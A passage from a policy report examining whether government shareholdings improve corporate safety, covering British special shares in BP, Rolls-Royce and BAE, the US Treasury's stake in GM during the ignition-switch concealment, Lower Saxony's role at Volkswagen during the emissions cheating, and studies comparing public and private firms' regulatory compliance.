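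None of the four examples is about safety. A director could perhaps have used the third to reject a dangerous well, but the rest of the list suggests that the Treasury was thinking about the navy's oil supply. In law, the directors' right was much wider than the golden share in US Steel, which covers only listed decisions, but the government chose to narrow it before the directors attended their first meeting.

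### More than seventy years as an owner

As far as is publicly known, neither director ever used the veto. The government could still have had influence, since managers who expect a veto may drop a plan before it reaches the board. But ministers repeatedly found that they could not direct the company even though the government owned it.

In 1929 some people wanted the government to make Anglo-Persian cut the price of petrol and kerosene in Britain. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the Commons that British prices were no higher than world prices and that no action was needed. He also published the Treasury letter for the first time, to show the terms of the government's veto. Churchill, who had told MPs in 1914 that the purchase would give the government control over the price of oil fuel, was now Baldwin's chancellor. Unlike motorists, the navy had a separate supply contract, so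 it did not need the veto to get a good price.

Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, complained in 1946 that despite the state's large holding he had no power over the company, although its conduct affected Britain's relations with Iran. Iran nationalised the company's assets there in 1951. Many historians partly blame the chairman, Sir William Fraser, who resisted concessions that British officials thought he should make. The government had kept its veto for this kind of dispute, since foreign policy was the first subject on the Treasury's list, but the veto could not force Fraser to offer Iran better terms.

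### The special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems

Margaret Thatcher's government began selling British Aerospace, now BAE Systems, in 1981 and sold Rolls-Royce in 1987. BAE makes warships, submarines and combat aircraft. Rolls-Royce makes aircraft engines and the reactors that power the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines. The business secretary holds one special share, with a face value of £1, in each company.

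The share protects certain rules in the company's articles of association, its basic rulebook. Shareholders in a British company can normally change the articles with three quarters of the votes cast. BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) also require the minister's written consent to change the rules on foreign ownership and directors' citizenship. The minister may speak about these matters at a shareholders' meeting but may not vote.

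BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and Rolls-Royce's *Annual Report 2025* set out the main current terms. The Rolls-Royce report confirms that the minister must still agree to any change in the nationality rules, but does not give their details. The details of those rules in the table, and the rule on winding up, come from Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022), which the company replaced in 2024.

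| Subject | Rolls-Royce | BAE Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign holdings | No single foreign holder may have more than 15% of the votes | The same limit, which also covers foreigners acting together |
| Board | At least half the directors British (2022) | A majority British |
| Top posts | Chief executive and chair from Britain, the US or the EU, and at least one of them British (2022) | Chief executive and any executive chair British |
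| Sales of assets | Consent needed to sell all or a material part of the submarine reactor business, or of the whole group | No consent needed |
| Winding up | Consent needed (2022) | No consent needed |

Rolls-Royce's 2022 articles of association let its board enforce the limit on foreign holdings. The board orders a foreign holder who reaches 15% to sell enough shares to comply within 21 days. The holder cannot vote until then, and if the holder does not sell the shares, the board does.

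The same articles define a "material" part of the reactor business as at least 25% of it, measured by net assets, sale price or average profits. If the business had net assets of £400 million, Rolls-Royce would need consent to sell a workshop for £100 million, but not to sell a less profitable one worth £90 million. Connected sales count together, so the company could not avoid the rule by selling a large plant in two halves.

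The government has loosened these terms. Until 2002, foreigners together could own no more than 49.5% of either company. Rolls-Royce's *Foreign Shareholding Limit* (2002) announced that the overall limit would end and that the required British share of the board would fall from 75% to a simple majority. In 2011, Rolls-Royce also secured a change to the rules on foreign managers, according to Arab News' *Rolls-Royce secures foreign management rule change* (2011).

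Foreigners can now own nearly all of BAE as long as they act separately. For example, seven unrelated foreign funds could each hold 14%, for a total of 98%. BAE's largest declared shareholder is the American investment firm Capital Group, with about 11%.

The government also gave up its right to appoint a director at BAE Systems in 2002, according to the company's announcement at the time. This was probably the greatest loss for oversight, because the minister learns little from the special share beyond proposed changes to the protected rules.

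### The European ruling on BAA

Britain lost another special share in court. When the government privatised the airports operator BAA in 1987, it kept a share that let it block BAA from winding itself up or selling certain airports. BAA's articles also prevented anyone from holding more than 15% of the voting shares. The European Commission argued that these rules broke the EU treaty's guarantee of free movement of capital, which lets investors from one member state buy shares in companies in another.

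In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2003), the government argued that the rules were ordinary company law, since any company may put unusual terms in its articles, and that they applied equally to British and foreign investors. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments. The state had imposed the rules as a public authority, because BAA's articles had needed a minister's approval under the Airports Act 1986. Equal treatment did not make the rules lawful, because a Spanish company has less reason to invest in BAA if it can never control it.

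A state could still defend such a restriction if it served an important public interest and went no further than necessary, but Britain did not try to. In 2002 the court had ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because investors could not tell when the government would refuse consent. On the same day it upheld Belgium's special rights over gas companies. Belgian ministers could oppose a company's decision only after it was made, within a fixed time and to protect energy supplies, and the company could appeal to a court. In 2007 the court ruled against the Volkswagen law, which protected a German state's influence over the carmaker.

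By this reasoning, a veto limited to defined safety risks, with deadlines and a right of appeal, would have had a better chance of being upheld than BAA's open-ended one. The court never ruled on the Rolls-Royce or BAE shares, and the treaty gives member states more freedom over arms production. Britain has since left the EU, so the treaty no longer binds it.

The government gave up its BAA share after the judgment, and a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006. The Civil Aviation Authority continued to license the airports and inspect them for safety, as it had when the minister held the share.

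### Blocking a sale without a share

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers many of the powers of a special share over companies in which the state owns no stake. Anyone who wants to acquire more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields must notify the government first, and a deal that goes ahead without approval is void. When the Act took effect in January 2022, there were 17 such fields, including defence, computing hardware and some kinds of AI. Ministers can also examine deals in other fields. If they find a risk to national security, they can attach conditions, block the deal or reverse it.

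The British government reversed a takeover of the country's largest chip factory, Newport Wafer Fab in Wales. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, raised its stake in the factory from 14% to 100% in July 2021. In November 2022 the business secretary ordered it to sell at least 86%, and Nexperia sold the factory to an American company, Vishay. The government could order the sale without owning a share in the factory or negotiating the right to do so with its owners.

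Older laws also sometimes let ministers limit a shareholder's stake in a company. Kuwait's state investment office bought more than 21% of BP after the British government sold its last shares in 1987. Ministers used competition law to make the office reduce its holding to 9.9%.

A government can also use a contract to protect itself against an unwelcome owner, without holding shares. BAE reports that Britain's defence ministry may end its contract for the Tempest combat aircraft if the ministry is concerned about a change in BAE's ownership. The US Defense Department has an agreement with BAE about how the company manages its American subsidiary, to satisfy US security requirements.

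The Act does not replace every special right, because it applies only when someone acquires a company or asset, or influence over one. Ministers cannot use it to dictate a chief executive's nationality when no such deal is taking place. But it covers far more companies than the government could hold special shares in. Its conditions can also target a single safety practice, for example by restricting a buyer's access to sensitive technology.

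### Accidents, inspectors and secrets

The British state still owned about half of BP when the company's drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in the North Sea in December 1965, killing 13 men. A public inquiry found that steel bars holding up the platform had probably fractured. The government's directors could veto decisions by BP's board, but that power gave them no way to detect a cracked bar. The inquiry recommended a safety code with legal force, and in 1971 Parliament passed an offshore safety law that applied to every operator in British waters, whether or not the state owned part of it.

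The government's directors could have made more use of their position to help local employees at Abadan, the company's huge refinery in Iran, who often worked in appalling conditions. A director might have refused to approve the budget until the company spent more on them. There is no known case of this, and the Treasury's promise to stay out of ordinary business would have discouraged it.

The business secretary's special share in Rolls-Royce gave no right to see the company's inspection records or ground its engines, so it was also no help when an engine failed in November 2010. The engine, a Trent 900, exploded on a Qantas airliner carrying 469 people out of Singapore, but the pilots landed safely. Australian investigators traced the explosion to a badly made oil pipe, which had cracked and started a fire. Europe's aviation safety regulator ordered airlines to inspect engines of the same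 type.

Rolls-Royce's managers run its safety work and answer to the company's board. Rolls-Royce's *Board Governance* (2024) lists safety among the regular items at board meetings, and a board committee also deals with it. In its latest annual report, Rolls-Royce describes its product safety risk as the lowest "for a generation". The special share gives the minister no means of checking this assessment.

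Britain divides these jobs most clearly in the submarine reactor business. Rolls-Royce needs the consent of the minister, who holds the special share, to sell a material part of that business. It also needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation to handle nuclear material at its Derby sites, and the regulator's inspectors can enter those sites and order work to stop.

The special share's rules on secrets were the closest it came to a safety practice. Under the 2022 articles, if Rolls-Royce's chief executive was not British, only British directors with security clearance could consider matters that required clearance. A British citizen also had to run the reactor business. These rules could help keep reactor designs from a foreign government, but they set no standard for how safely Rolls-Royce built the reactors.

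## General Motors and Volkswagen: safety and emissions failures under state shareholders

In 2009 the US Treasury owned most of the shares in General Motors, the largest American carmaker, and chose ten of its thirteen directors. It was still a large shareholder when GM staff concealed a deadly defect in the company's ignition switches. At Volkswagen, the German state of Lower Saxony had two directors and a fifth of the votes while the company cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars. Both governments had much more say over the board than the US government has at Intel or the British government has at Rolls-Royce, where Britain's special share does not entitle the minister to choose any directors.

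### The Treasury's stake in GM

GM ran out of money in the 2008 financial crisis, and the Bush and Obama administrations spent $49.5 billion to rescue it. In July 2009 a new company bought most of the bankrupt carmaker's business, and the Treasury exchanged most of its loans for shares in the new GM. GAO's *Financial Assistance* (2010) puts the holding at 60.8% of the ordinary shares. The Treasury designated ten directors, five of whom had sat on the old company's board. The Canadian government and a health-care trust for retired workers designated one director each.

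With 60.8% of the votes, the Treasury could have replaced the whole board, but it had already promised to use very little of this power. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2009) on the rescue said that the government would manage its stake in a "hands-off, commercial manner" and sell it as soon as practicable. It would vote only on directors and major corporate events, and no government employee would join the board. This restraint was only a policy, which the administration could have changed, whereas a contract dictates most of the government's votes at Intel.

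The policy had a good reason behind it. GAO found that dealership closures were the most common subject of the letters members of Congress had sent to GM and Chrysler. About 60% of the bills aimed at the car industry tried to limit these closures. If Treasury had run GM to please Congress, it would probably have spent much of its time saving dealerships.

But the Treasury did set conditions on matters it cared about. It required GM to build some of its vehicles in the United States and to report how it used the rescue money, as GAO noted in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014) also lists limits on executives' pay and a ban on owning corporate jets. None of these conditions concerned vehicle safety.

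The Treasury's staff were not well placed to judge safety either. GAO doubted that the department could keep enough experts even to assess the carmakers' finances. Harry Wilson, a member of the task force that restructured GM, later said that the group never met the company's lower-level engineers and did not know about the faulty ignition switch, according to Fox Business' *Auto task force members say were not aware of GM's faulty ignition switch*.

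The Treasury's stake in GM fell to 33% when the company returned to the stock market in November 2010, and to about 19% in December 2012 (*US Sells Remaining GM Stock*, 2013). The Treasury sold its last shares on 9 December 2013 (ProPublica, *Bailout Events for December 2013*, 2013). Taxpayers lost $10.5 billion on the rescue.

### How the ignition switch failed

The ignition switch turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes, and airbags. A driver could therefore lose much of their control over the car and crash without an airbag.

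After the recall, GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why it had taken so long. *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014) summarised his findings for the Senate. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had also received years of evidence, which the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) describes. The table shows the two accounts alongside the Treasury's holding.

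| Date | Inside GM | At the regulator | Treasury's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An engineer approves a switch that fails GM's own specification | | None |
| 2004–05 | Engineers learn of the stalling and decide it is not a safety problem | An owner's letter and a GM field report describe the defect | None |
| 2006 | The same engineer strengthens the switch but keeps the old part number | | None |
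| 2007 | Staff notice that airbags are failing to inflate in one model, the Cobalt | Staff overlook a police report linking the switch to the airbags, and drop a proposed investigation | None |
| 2011 | Outside lawyers warn of punitive damages | The Cobalt ranks second of 22 models for injury incidents involving airbags | About a third |
| Spring 2012 | Investigators, some supervisors and company lawyers know that the switch can disable the airbags | GM does not report the link | About a third |
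| 2013 | An outside expert discovers that the switch has changed | An official complains that GM is slow to act | About 19%, then none |
| February 2014 | The board hears of the defect, and GM begins the recall | GM reports the defect | None |

The unchanged part number misled GM's investigators for years. Cars built after the change had far fewer of these accidents, but their switches had the same part number as the old ones, so the switch did not seem to explain the difference. The engineer told safety engineers that he had not altered it. An expert working for people suing GM X-rayed two switches and saw that they differed, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM then took another ten months to start the recall.

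Valukas blamed individual errors, confusing committees and a lack of urgency. In *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, the U.S. Department of Justice's 2015 release on GM's settlement, prosecutors say that GM also deceived the regulator from the spring of 2012 to February 2014. The law gave GM five working days to report a safety defect, but GM took about 20 months. Staff kept the inquiry outside the normal recall process, and at least twice GM gave the regulator misleading assurances about how quickly it dealt with defects. Meanwhile, its dealers sold used cars containing the switch, with GM's certificate that the ignition was safe.

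The prosecutors' account of the concealment deserves more weight than Valukas's, because GM admitted the facts in it, whereas Valukas was working for GM's board. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* calls his inquiry "damage control". It objects that Valukas ignored about 2,000 death and injury claims that GM had reported to the regulator, and that he treated the defect as an airbag problem, although a car that stalls on the road is dangerous even if its airbags work.

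In 2005 GM rejected a new design for the head of the key that could have reduced the danger for less than a dollar a car. That would have come to about $2 million for the roughly 2 million cars it had recalled by March 2014.

### What the directors heard

The directors heard nothing about the switch until February 2014, after the Treasury had sold its shares. *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), a Delaware judge's opinion on a shareholders' suit, describes why the information didn't reach them. GM's legal department reviewed every serious accident claim, but a committee of lawyers could settle one for up to $5 million without telling the company's general counsel. In 2013 outside lawyers warned that a jury in one case would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM settled the case for $5 million, the most the committee could approve on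 its own, so neither the general counsel nor the board saw the warning.

No board committee was responsible for vehicle safety as a whole, and the directors seldom discussed particular recalls. They created a finance and risk committee in August 2010 and appointed a chief risk officer soon after. A year later they gave the officer's duties to the general auditor, and in August 2012, a few months after the concealment began, they abolished the committee. The committee might not have found the defect, since it also dealt with tax, insurance and currency risks, but its duties included checking that warnings about risk reached the right people.

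The shareholders wanted the directors to pay for GM's losses because the directors had set up no system for reporting dangerous defects. Glasscock dismissed the suit because Delaware holds directors liable for poor oversight only if they act in bad faith, and the bad result did not prove that they had. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in *In Re General Motors Company* (2016). So a government that picks the directors of an American company cannot count on the threat of a lawsuit to make them look for safety problems. It has to ask them to look, which the Treasury did not do.

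### What the regulator missed

NHTSA could have found the defect without GM's confession. Between 2003 and the recall, it received 9,266 complaints from owners of the affected models and about 2,000 death and injury reports from GM. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper wrote that a Cobalt's airbags had not inflated when the car hit trees because its switch appeared to have been in the accessory position. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file and failed to record the trooper's finding. The agency considered opening an investigation that November but did not, and when the person monitoring the issue left in 2008, nobody took over.

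The Office of Inspector General found that the office responsible was badly run and short of skills. By 2014 one employee was spending half his working time screening about 330 complaints a day, and he set aside nine in ten. An employee hired to review child seats was analysing airbags without any training in them. The regulator had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check the data they submitted, which one director called the "honor system".

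Punishing GM after the recall required legal powers. The company paid the regulator $35 million, the maximum civil fine, and in 2015 it forfeited $900 million to settle the criminal case. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports that GM's compensation fund for victims had by then accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, although GM itself had acknowledged only 15 deaths. Prosecutors also made GM accept an independent monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company* lists the monitor's tasks, which included checking whether engineers' findings from lawsuits reached the people who decided on recalls. The Treasury could have asked GM's board for such a check in 2009.

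The rescue did bring in one more investigator, the special inspector general Congress had created to prevent fraud in the bailout programme, who helped to build the criminal case. The office's authority came from the public money in GM, but it joined the investigation only after the recall.

### Volkswagen and its home state

Volkswagen has its headquarters in Wolfsburg, Lower Saxony, and employs more than 100,000 people in the state. Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes but about 12% of the capital, because other investors own many non-voting shares. The Porsche and Piëch families control more than half of the votes.

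Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Volkswagen's supervisory board has 20 members, ten of whom represent employees. Lower Saxony appoints two others, who in 2015 were the state's premier, Stephan Weil, and its economics minister, Olaf Lies. If the state's two directors vote with the ten employee representatives, they have 12 of the 20 votes and can outvote the families' representatives.

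The Volkswagen law, which West Germany passed when it privatised the company in 1960, gives the state more protection. Major decisions, such as changes to a company's charter, normally need three quarters of the votes in Germany but more than 80% at Volkswagen, so Lower Saxony can block them on its own. Building or moving a factory requires two thirds of the supervisory board.

After the European Court of Justice ruled against the law in 2007, Germany repealed two parts of it. One had capped each shareholder's votes at 20% of the total, and the other had guaranteed the state's seats, which the company's articles now provide for. Germany kept the 80% rule, and in 2013 the court accepted that Germany had complied with the ruling. The state's special rights protect jobs and Volkswagen's independence but do not cover the design of its engines or the software that controls them.

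### How the emissions software worked

Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these readings matched a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it weakened them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

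The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, uncovered the problem more or less by accident. It wanted to show Europe that diesel cars could meet the strict American limits on the road, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three diesel cars in California carrying portable measuring equipment. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times.

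The university published the results in May 2014, and California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency began to question Volkswagen. The company blamed technical faults. It recalled the cars that December to update their software, but they were still far over the limit when California retested them. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted it had cheated, and its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned.

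### What Lower Saxony's directors knew and did

Weil and Lies both said they first learned of the cheating in September 2015. Lies told the BBC that the supervisory board had heard only shortly before the press. He asked why nobody had informed it earlier, since the American inquiries had been under way for more than a year. No court has found that either man knew earlier. Volkswagen never published the full findings of its law firm's inquiry, so outsiders cannot check the directors' accounts against company records as closely as they can at GM.

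The state's conduct afterwards was mixed. At the shareholders' meeting in June 2016, Lower Saxony abstained from the vote to endorse the past work of Winterkorn and of Herbert Diess, the head of the Volkswagen brand, because prosecutors were investigating the company's disclosures. The abstention was mild criticism from a shareholder with 20% of the votes, and it could not have changed the result.

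Weil had also let Volkswagen read a speech about its fraud before he gave it to the state parliament in October 2015. When a newspaper revealed this in 2017, he said that the company had only checked facts and legal risks, and that he had kept his criticism in the speech. The checks had a legitimate purpose because Volkswagen faced very expensive lawsuits, but they also let the company comment on a speech by the premier who was supposed to oversee it.

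Lower Saxony punished Volkswagen despite owning shares in it. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig, a city in the state, fined the company €1 billion, which went into the state's budget. Because Lower Saxony owned about 12% of Volkswagen's capital, it indirectly bore roughly €120 million of the fine, leaving it a net gain of about €880 million. By then Volkswagen had pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, most of it for owners of the affected cars.

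### Five conditions at two carmakers

| Condition | Treasury at GM | Lower Saxony at Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Financial reports; its chosen directors heard nothing of the switch | Two seats on the supervisory board, which heard at the last moment |
| A right that covers the decision | Power to replace the board until November 2010, but none to order a recall | Two of 20 votes on the supervisory board; a veto over charter changes |
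| Expertise | Mainly financial | Two politicians without an engineering staff |
| A motive to put safety first | Recover the money and sell | Protect jobs, taxes and dividends |
| Freedom to use the right | Limited by its own policy | Free to vote its shares, but its directors owe loyalty to the company |

Both governments lacked information, and better access would have helped most at GM, where lawyers' reports linked the ignition switch to the airbags as early as April 2012. The Treasury could have obtained such reports. As an owner with 60.8% of the votes, it could have chosen directors who wanted a safety committee and told them to review every fatal accident claim. It didn't ask for this information because it had bought the shares to save GM from collapse and wanted to sell them quickly.

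A recall would also have cost the Treasury money. GM's recalls reduced its earnings by about $1.5 billion in the first half of 2014. If GM had borne the same cost in 2012, the Treasury, which owned a third of the company, would have borne about $500 million of it. That is 1% of what the government had spent on the rescue, so it was not a strong reason to hide a deadly defect. There is also no evidence that the Treasury knew of one.

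The Treasury's interest as an investor was clearer in the bankruptcy. The new GM accepted claims from people injured after July 2009 but left most earlier claims with the old company, which had little money to pay them. GM said in a filing, reported by Insurance Journal in 2015, that the government had stipulated that the new company should abandon most of the old liabilities. Buyers in bankruptcy commonly do this, and the rescue would have cost more without it. But it protected the public's investment partly at the expense of people whom the switch had already injured. The Center for Auto Safety sued to obtain the Treasury's emails on the subject.

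At Volkswagen, it mattered more that Lower Saxony had no right to approve or ban a car model. That was the job of a federal agency, which also failed to catch the cheating. Even if Weil had suspected the software in 2014, he and Lies had only two of the 20 board votes. They could have questioned the managers and looked for allies among the employees' directors, who represented workers whose jobs depended on selling the cars.

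The GM and Volkswagen cases show that a large stake and a say in choosing the board are not enough to expose a hidden danger, but they do not show that state ownership causes concealment. GM's engineer approved the switch seven years before the Treasury owned any shares, and other carmakers have hidden defects without a government shareholder. Toyota admitted in 2014 that it had misled the public about cars that accelerated by themselves, and paid $1.2 billion. The Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* identifies Honda as the manufacturer that, according to the inspector general's audit, left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. Caterpillar and Cummins were among the engine makers that settled similar American claims about diesel emissions in 1998. Only a comparison of many firms could show whether state-owned ones behave worse.

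### Whether a better-equipped owner would have noticed

Supporters of public stakes could reply that neither government tried to be a safety-minded owner. The Treasury might have hired a few engineers, given them access to GM's accident files and told them to put safety ahead of the share price. That could well have worked, because one engineer could have read the three or four complaints about the affected cars that came in each working day, whereas NHTSA's screener had to handle complaints about the whole industry. GM also had the lawyers' reports, which the regulator did not see.

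But the false answer about the switch that misled GM's own investigators might have misled the engineers too. NHTSA had a safety mandate, technical staff and the power to demand records, and it still missed a police report that described the defect. More staff and better training at NHTSA would have helped the owners of every make of car. For the same money, a Treasury team would have watched only GM and disbanded when the government sold its shares, two months before the recall.

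A team of this kind would have had a harder time at Volkswagen, because the company's official test results looked fine. The engineers in West Virginia found the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, with a budget of less than $100,000 and no rights in the company. Lower Saxony could have paid for the same test without owning any shares. When Volkswagen kept denying the fraud, California and the federal government could refuse to let it sell next year's cars, which a shareholder with 20% of the votes could not do.

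## How strictly governments regulate what they own

GM and Volkswagen became notorious because they hid something, so we can't infer from them whether publicly owned businesses are less safe in general. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared thousands of public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws. The public facilities broke the rules more often, and there is some evidence that regulators punished them less.

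### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The two political scientists used the Environmental Protection Agency's records. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Public bodies owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied all 4,277 American water utilities that served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. About 89% of these utilities were public.

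They chose these industries because public and private operators do much the same work in them. They adjusted for each facility's size and past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years. For water utilities, they also adjusted for whether the water came from rivers or underground.

| Measure | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
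|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 1 percentage point more likely, or about 9% above the average rate | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority violator" of those rules | 1 percentage point more likely, or about 20% above the average rate | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 0.02 more a year, or 14% of the average | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 0.18 more a year, or 29% of the average | Yes |
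| Receiving any sanction for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Receiving a fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Facing formal action for a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in violations are small but consistent. In a given year, about one more in every 100 power plants and hospitals would be in violation if all were public than if all were private. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the comparison to large air polluters in every industry, the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the wider group included very different kinds of plant.

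The evidence on penalties is weaker, since only the result for fines is statistically significant. If ownership made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one found for water utilities would still occur about 18% of the time. The authors argue that the water utility result counts anyway because their data cover nearly every utility of that size, but complete data don't rule out chance.

The split between public and private ownership of these facilities was also not random. A city may run a hospital because no company wanted it, and such a hospital could be harder to run well under any owner. The figures on local poverty and income address only part of this problem.

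### Why a public body can resist its regulator

A private company that has to install new filters can usually raise its prices or borrow the money. The manager of a city waterworks may first have to persuade elected politicians to raise water bills, so Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers find it harder to obey the rules. Public managers also risk less by breaking them, because a fine falls on the same public that the regulator is trying to protect, and no regulator can close a town's only water supplier.

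Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court over its Tellico Dam, which conflicted with the law on endangered species, but Congress then exempted the dam. The study takes these explanations from older research and does not test them directly. Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

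Most of this would not apply to a chip company such as Intel, in which the government owns 10%. Intel can raise money without asking voters, and its private shareholders would bear most of any fine. But it could still have political allies, because an administration that has presented a company's success as its own may well protect it, as Congress protected the dam.

In most of these cases the regulator did not own the facility. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while federal and state agencies enforced the law. The study therefore suggests that regulators may be lenient with a public body even when they have no financial stake in it, but it cannot show how much more lenient a stake would make them.

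### Nuclear plants and coal mines under different owners

A private owner under pressure to make money might also cut corners. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American electricity companies whose prices the state controlled sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices, which gave regulators a chance to see whether this pressure made reactors less safe. The sales changed how the reactors' owners made money, but they were not privatizations.

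*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest over the same years. This method removes the effects of nationwide trends and of lasting differences between the two groups. Fires, unplanned changes in power, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the reactors that were sold, even though they produced more electricity. Serious events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

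Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Together, the two studies give good reason to think that the sales did not make these reactors less safe, but they do not give good reason to think that the sales made the reactors safer.

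Hausman argues that a company selling power at market prices loses a lot of profit whenever its reactor stops, so it has a reason to prevent the faults that stop it. A company with regulated prices could pass more of its costs on to customers. She adds that this incentive works only if a strict regulator can shut down an unsafe plant, and that she cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe with her data. An AI company that can keep selling a model after it fails a safety test has no comparable reason to be careful.

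The quality of the regulator's staff also matters, though perhaps not much. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that the American nuclear regulator tends to send its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling inspectors' experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. They estimate that even this small improvement saves the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue.

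The evidence on private owners of coal mines is less reassuring. Gilje and Wittry found that workplace safety in American mines got much worse under companies listed on the stock market than under other private owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. Their evidence suggests that this happened because shareholders in a listed company know less than its managers do, and because owners of unlisted mines often have ties to the local community. A government that buys a few per cent of a listed company without a right to see its records would also know less than the managers.

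### Political connections and deaths at work

The most striking numbers on workplace deaths come from China, but they concern companies' political connections rather than the state's shares in them. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that workers died at two to three times the rate in connected companies as in unconnected ones. The pattern also appeared in comparisons of the same company over time, which makes it less likely that connected companies simply did more dangerous work.

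Fisman and Wang also found that officials reported fewer major safety violations at connected companies than at others in years without a fatal accident, but reported them at the same rate in years with one. Inspectors may have been overlooking problems until a death made that impossible. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces that promoted safety officials only if they met safety targets.

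State ownership does not necessarily protect a company from inspectors, and a company can have powerful friends without it. The finding applies to American stakes only if they bring such protection. Intel's contact with the White House in August 2025 shows how close a company and an administration can become, but no one has shown that it led any inspector to go easier on Intel. If it ever did, the Chinese evidence suggests that rewarding regulators for safety results would help.

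### State-owned companies with better environmental records

The largest of these comparisons favours state ownership. *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) covers listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. A company counted as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25% of the votes or held at least 25% of the freely traded shares. The state-owned companies had better environmental ratings than the others and emitted less carbon dioxide.

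In a 2018 presentation using data up to 2014, Hsu and colleagues reported that state-owned companies scored 2.5 points higher than similar companies on a scale from 0 to 100, a difference that was only weakly significant. The difference was 4 points in emerging economies and 1.6 points in developed countries, where it was not statistically significant. In North America, state-owned companies scored lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance too.

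The same presentation estimates that each additional percentage point of freely traded shares held by a government was associated with a rise of 0.063 points in the score. If that held for a technology company, a 10% stake would be associated with a rise of about 0.6 points out of 100, which is too small to notice.

State ownership would look better than it is if governments had kept clean companies and sold dirty ones. Companies that the state had owned years earlier still had better ratings, which counts against selective selling, but states may have chosen to own cleaner kinds of company in the first place. The Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 provides a better test. After it, the scores of state-owned utilities rose about 6 points more than those of other utilities. Companies also improved when the government that owned them moved to the left, which suggests that they were responding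 to what their owner wanted.

The ratings are a rough guide to safety. They draw on companies' own reports and websites as well as the press and campaign groups, so they partly measure how well a company describes its policies. BP scored 89.9 in the presentation's list of large companies for 2010, the year of its Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Carbon dioxide figures are harder to manipulate, but a company can cut its emissions and still run a dangerous plant.

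These results support a serious argument for public ownership. A government answers to the people who live downwind of a factory, so it may accept a lower profit to give them cleaner air, which earns a private investor nothing. As an owner, it can also act in situations that lawmakers did not foresee. Hsu and colleagues found a larger effect in countries with weak environmental rules, so ownership may partly make up for gaps in regulation. Supporters of public stakes in AI companies could reasonably expect the same where AI laws are weak.

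But the effect of state ownership on a company's environmental record depends on which part of the state is the owner. Hsu and colleagues found no effect when the shareholder was a foreign government or a sovereign wealth fund, and they think such funds care more about returns. *Government's green grip* reports that in China, companies under the most central or the most local control had worse environmental records than those under the levels of government in between. Officials explain the American stakes in terms of returns and domestic production, which makes the government look more like a wealth fund than an owner that wants to reduce pollution.

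### What a strict rule costs a part-owner

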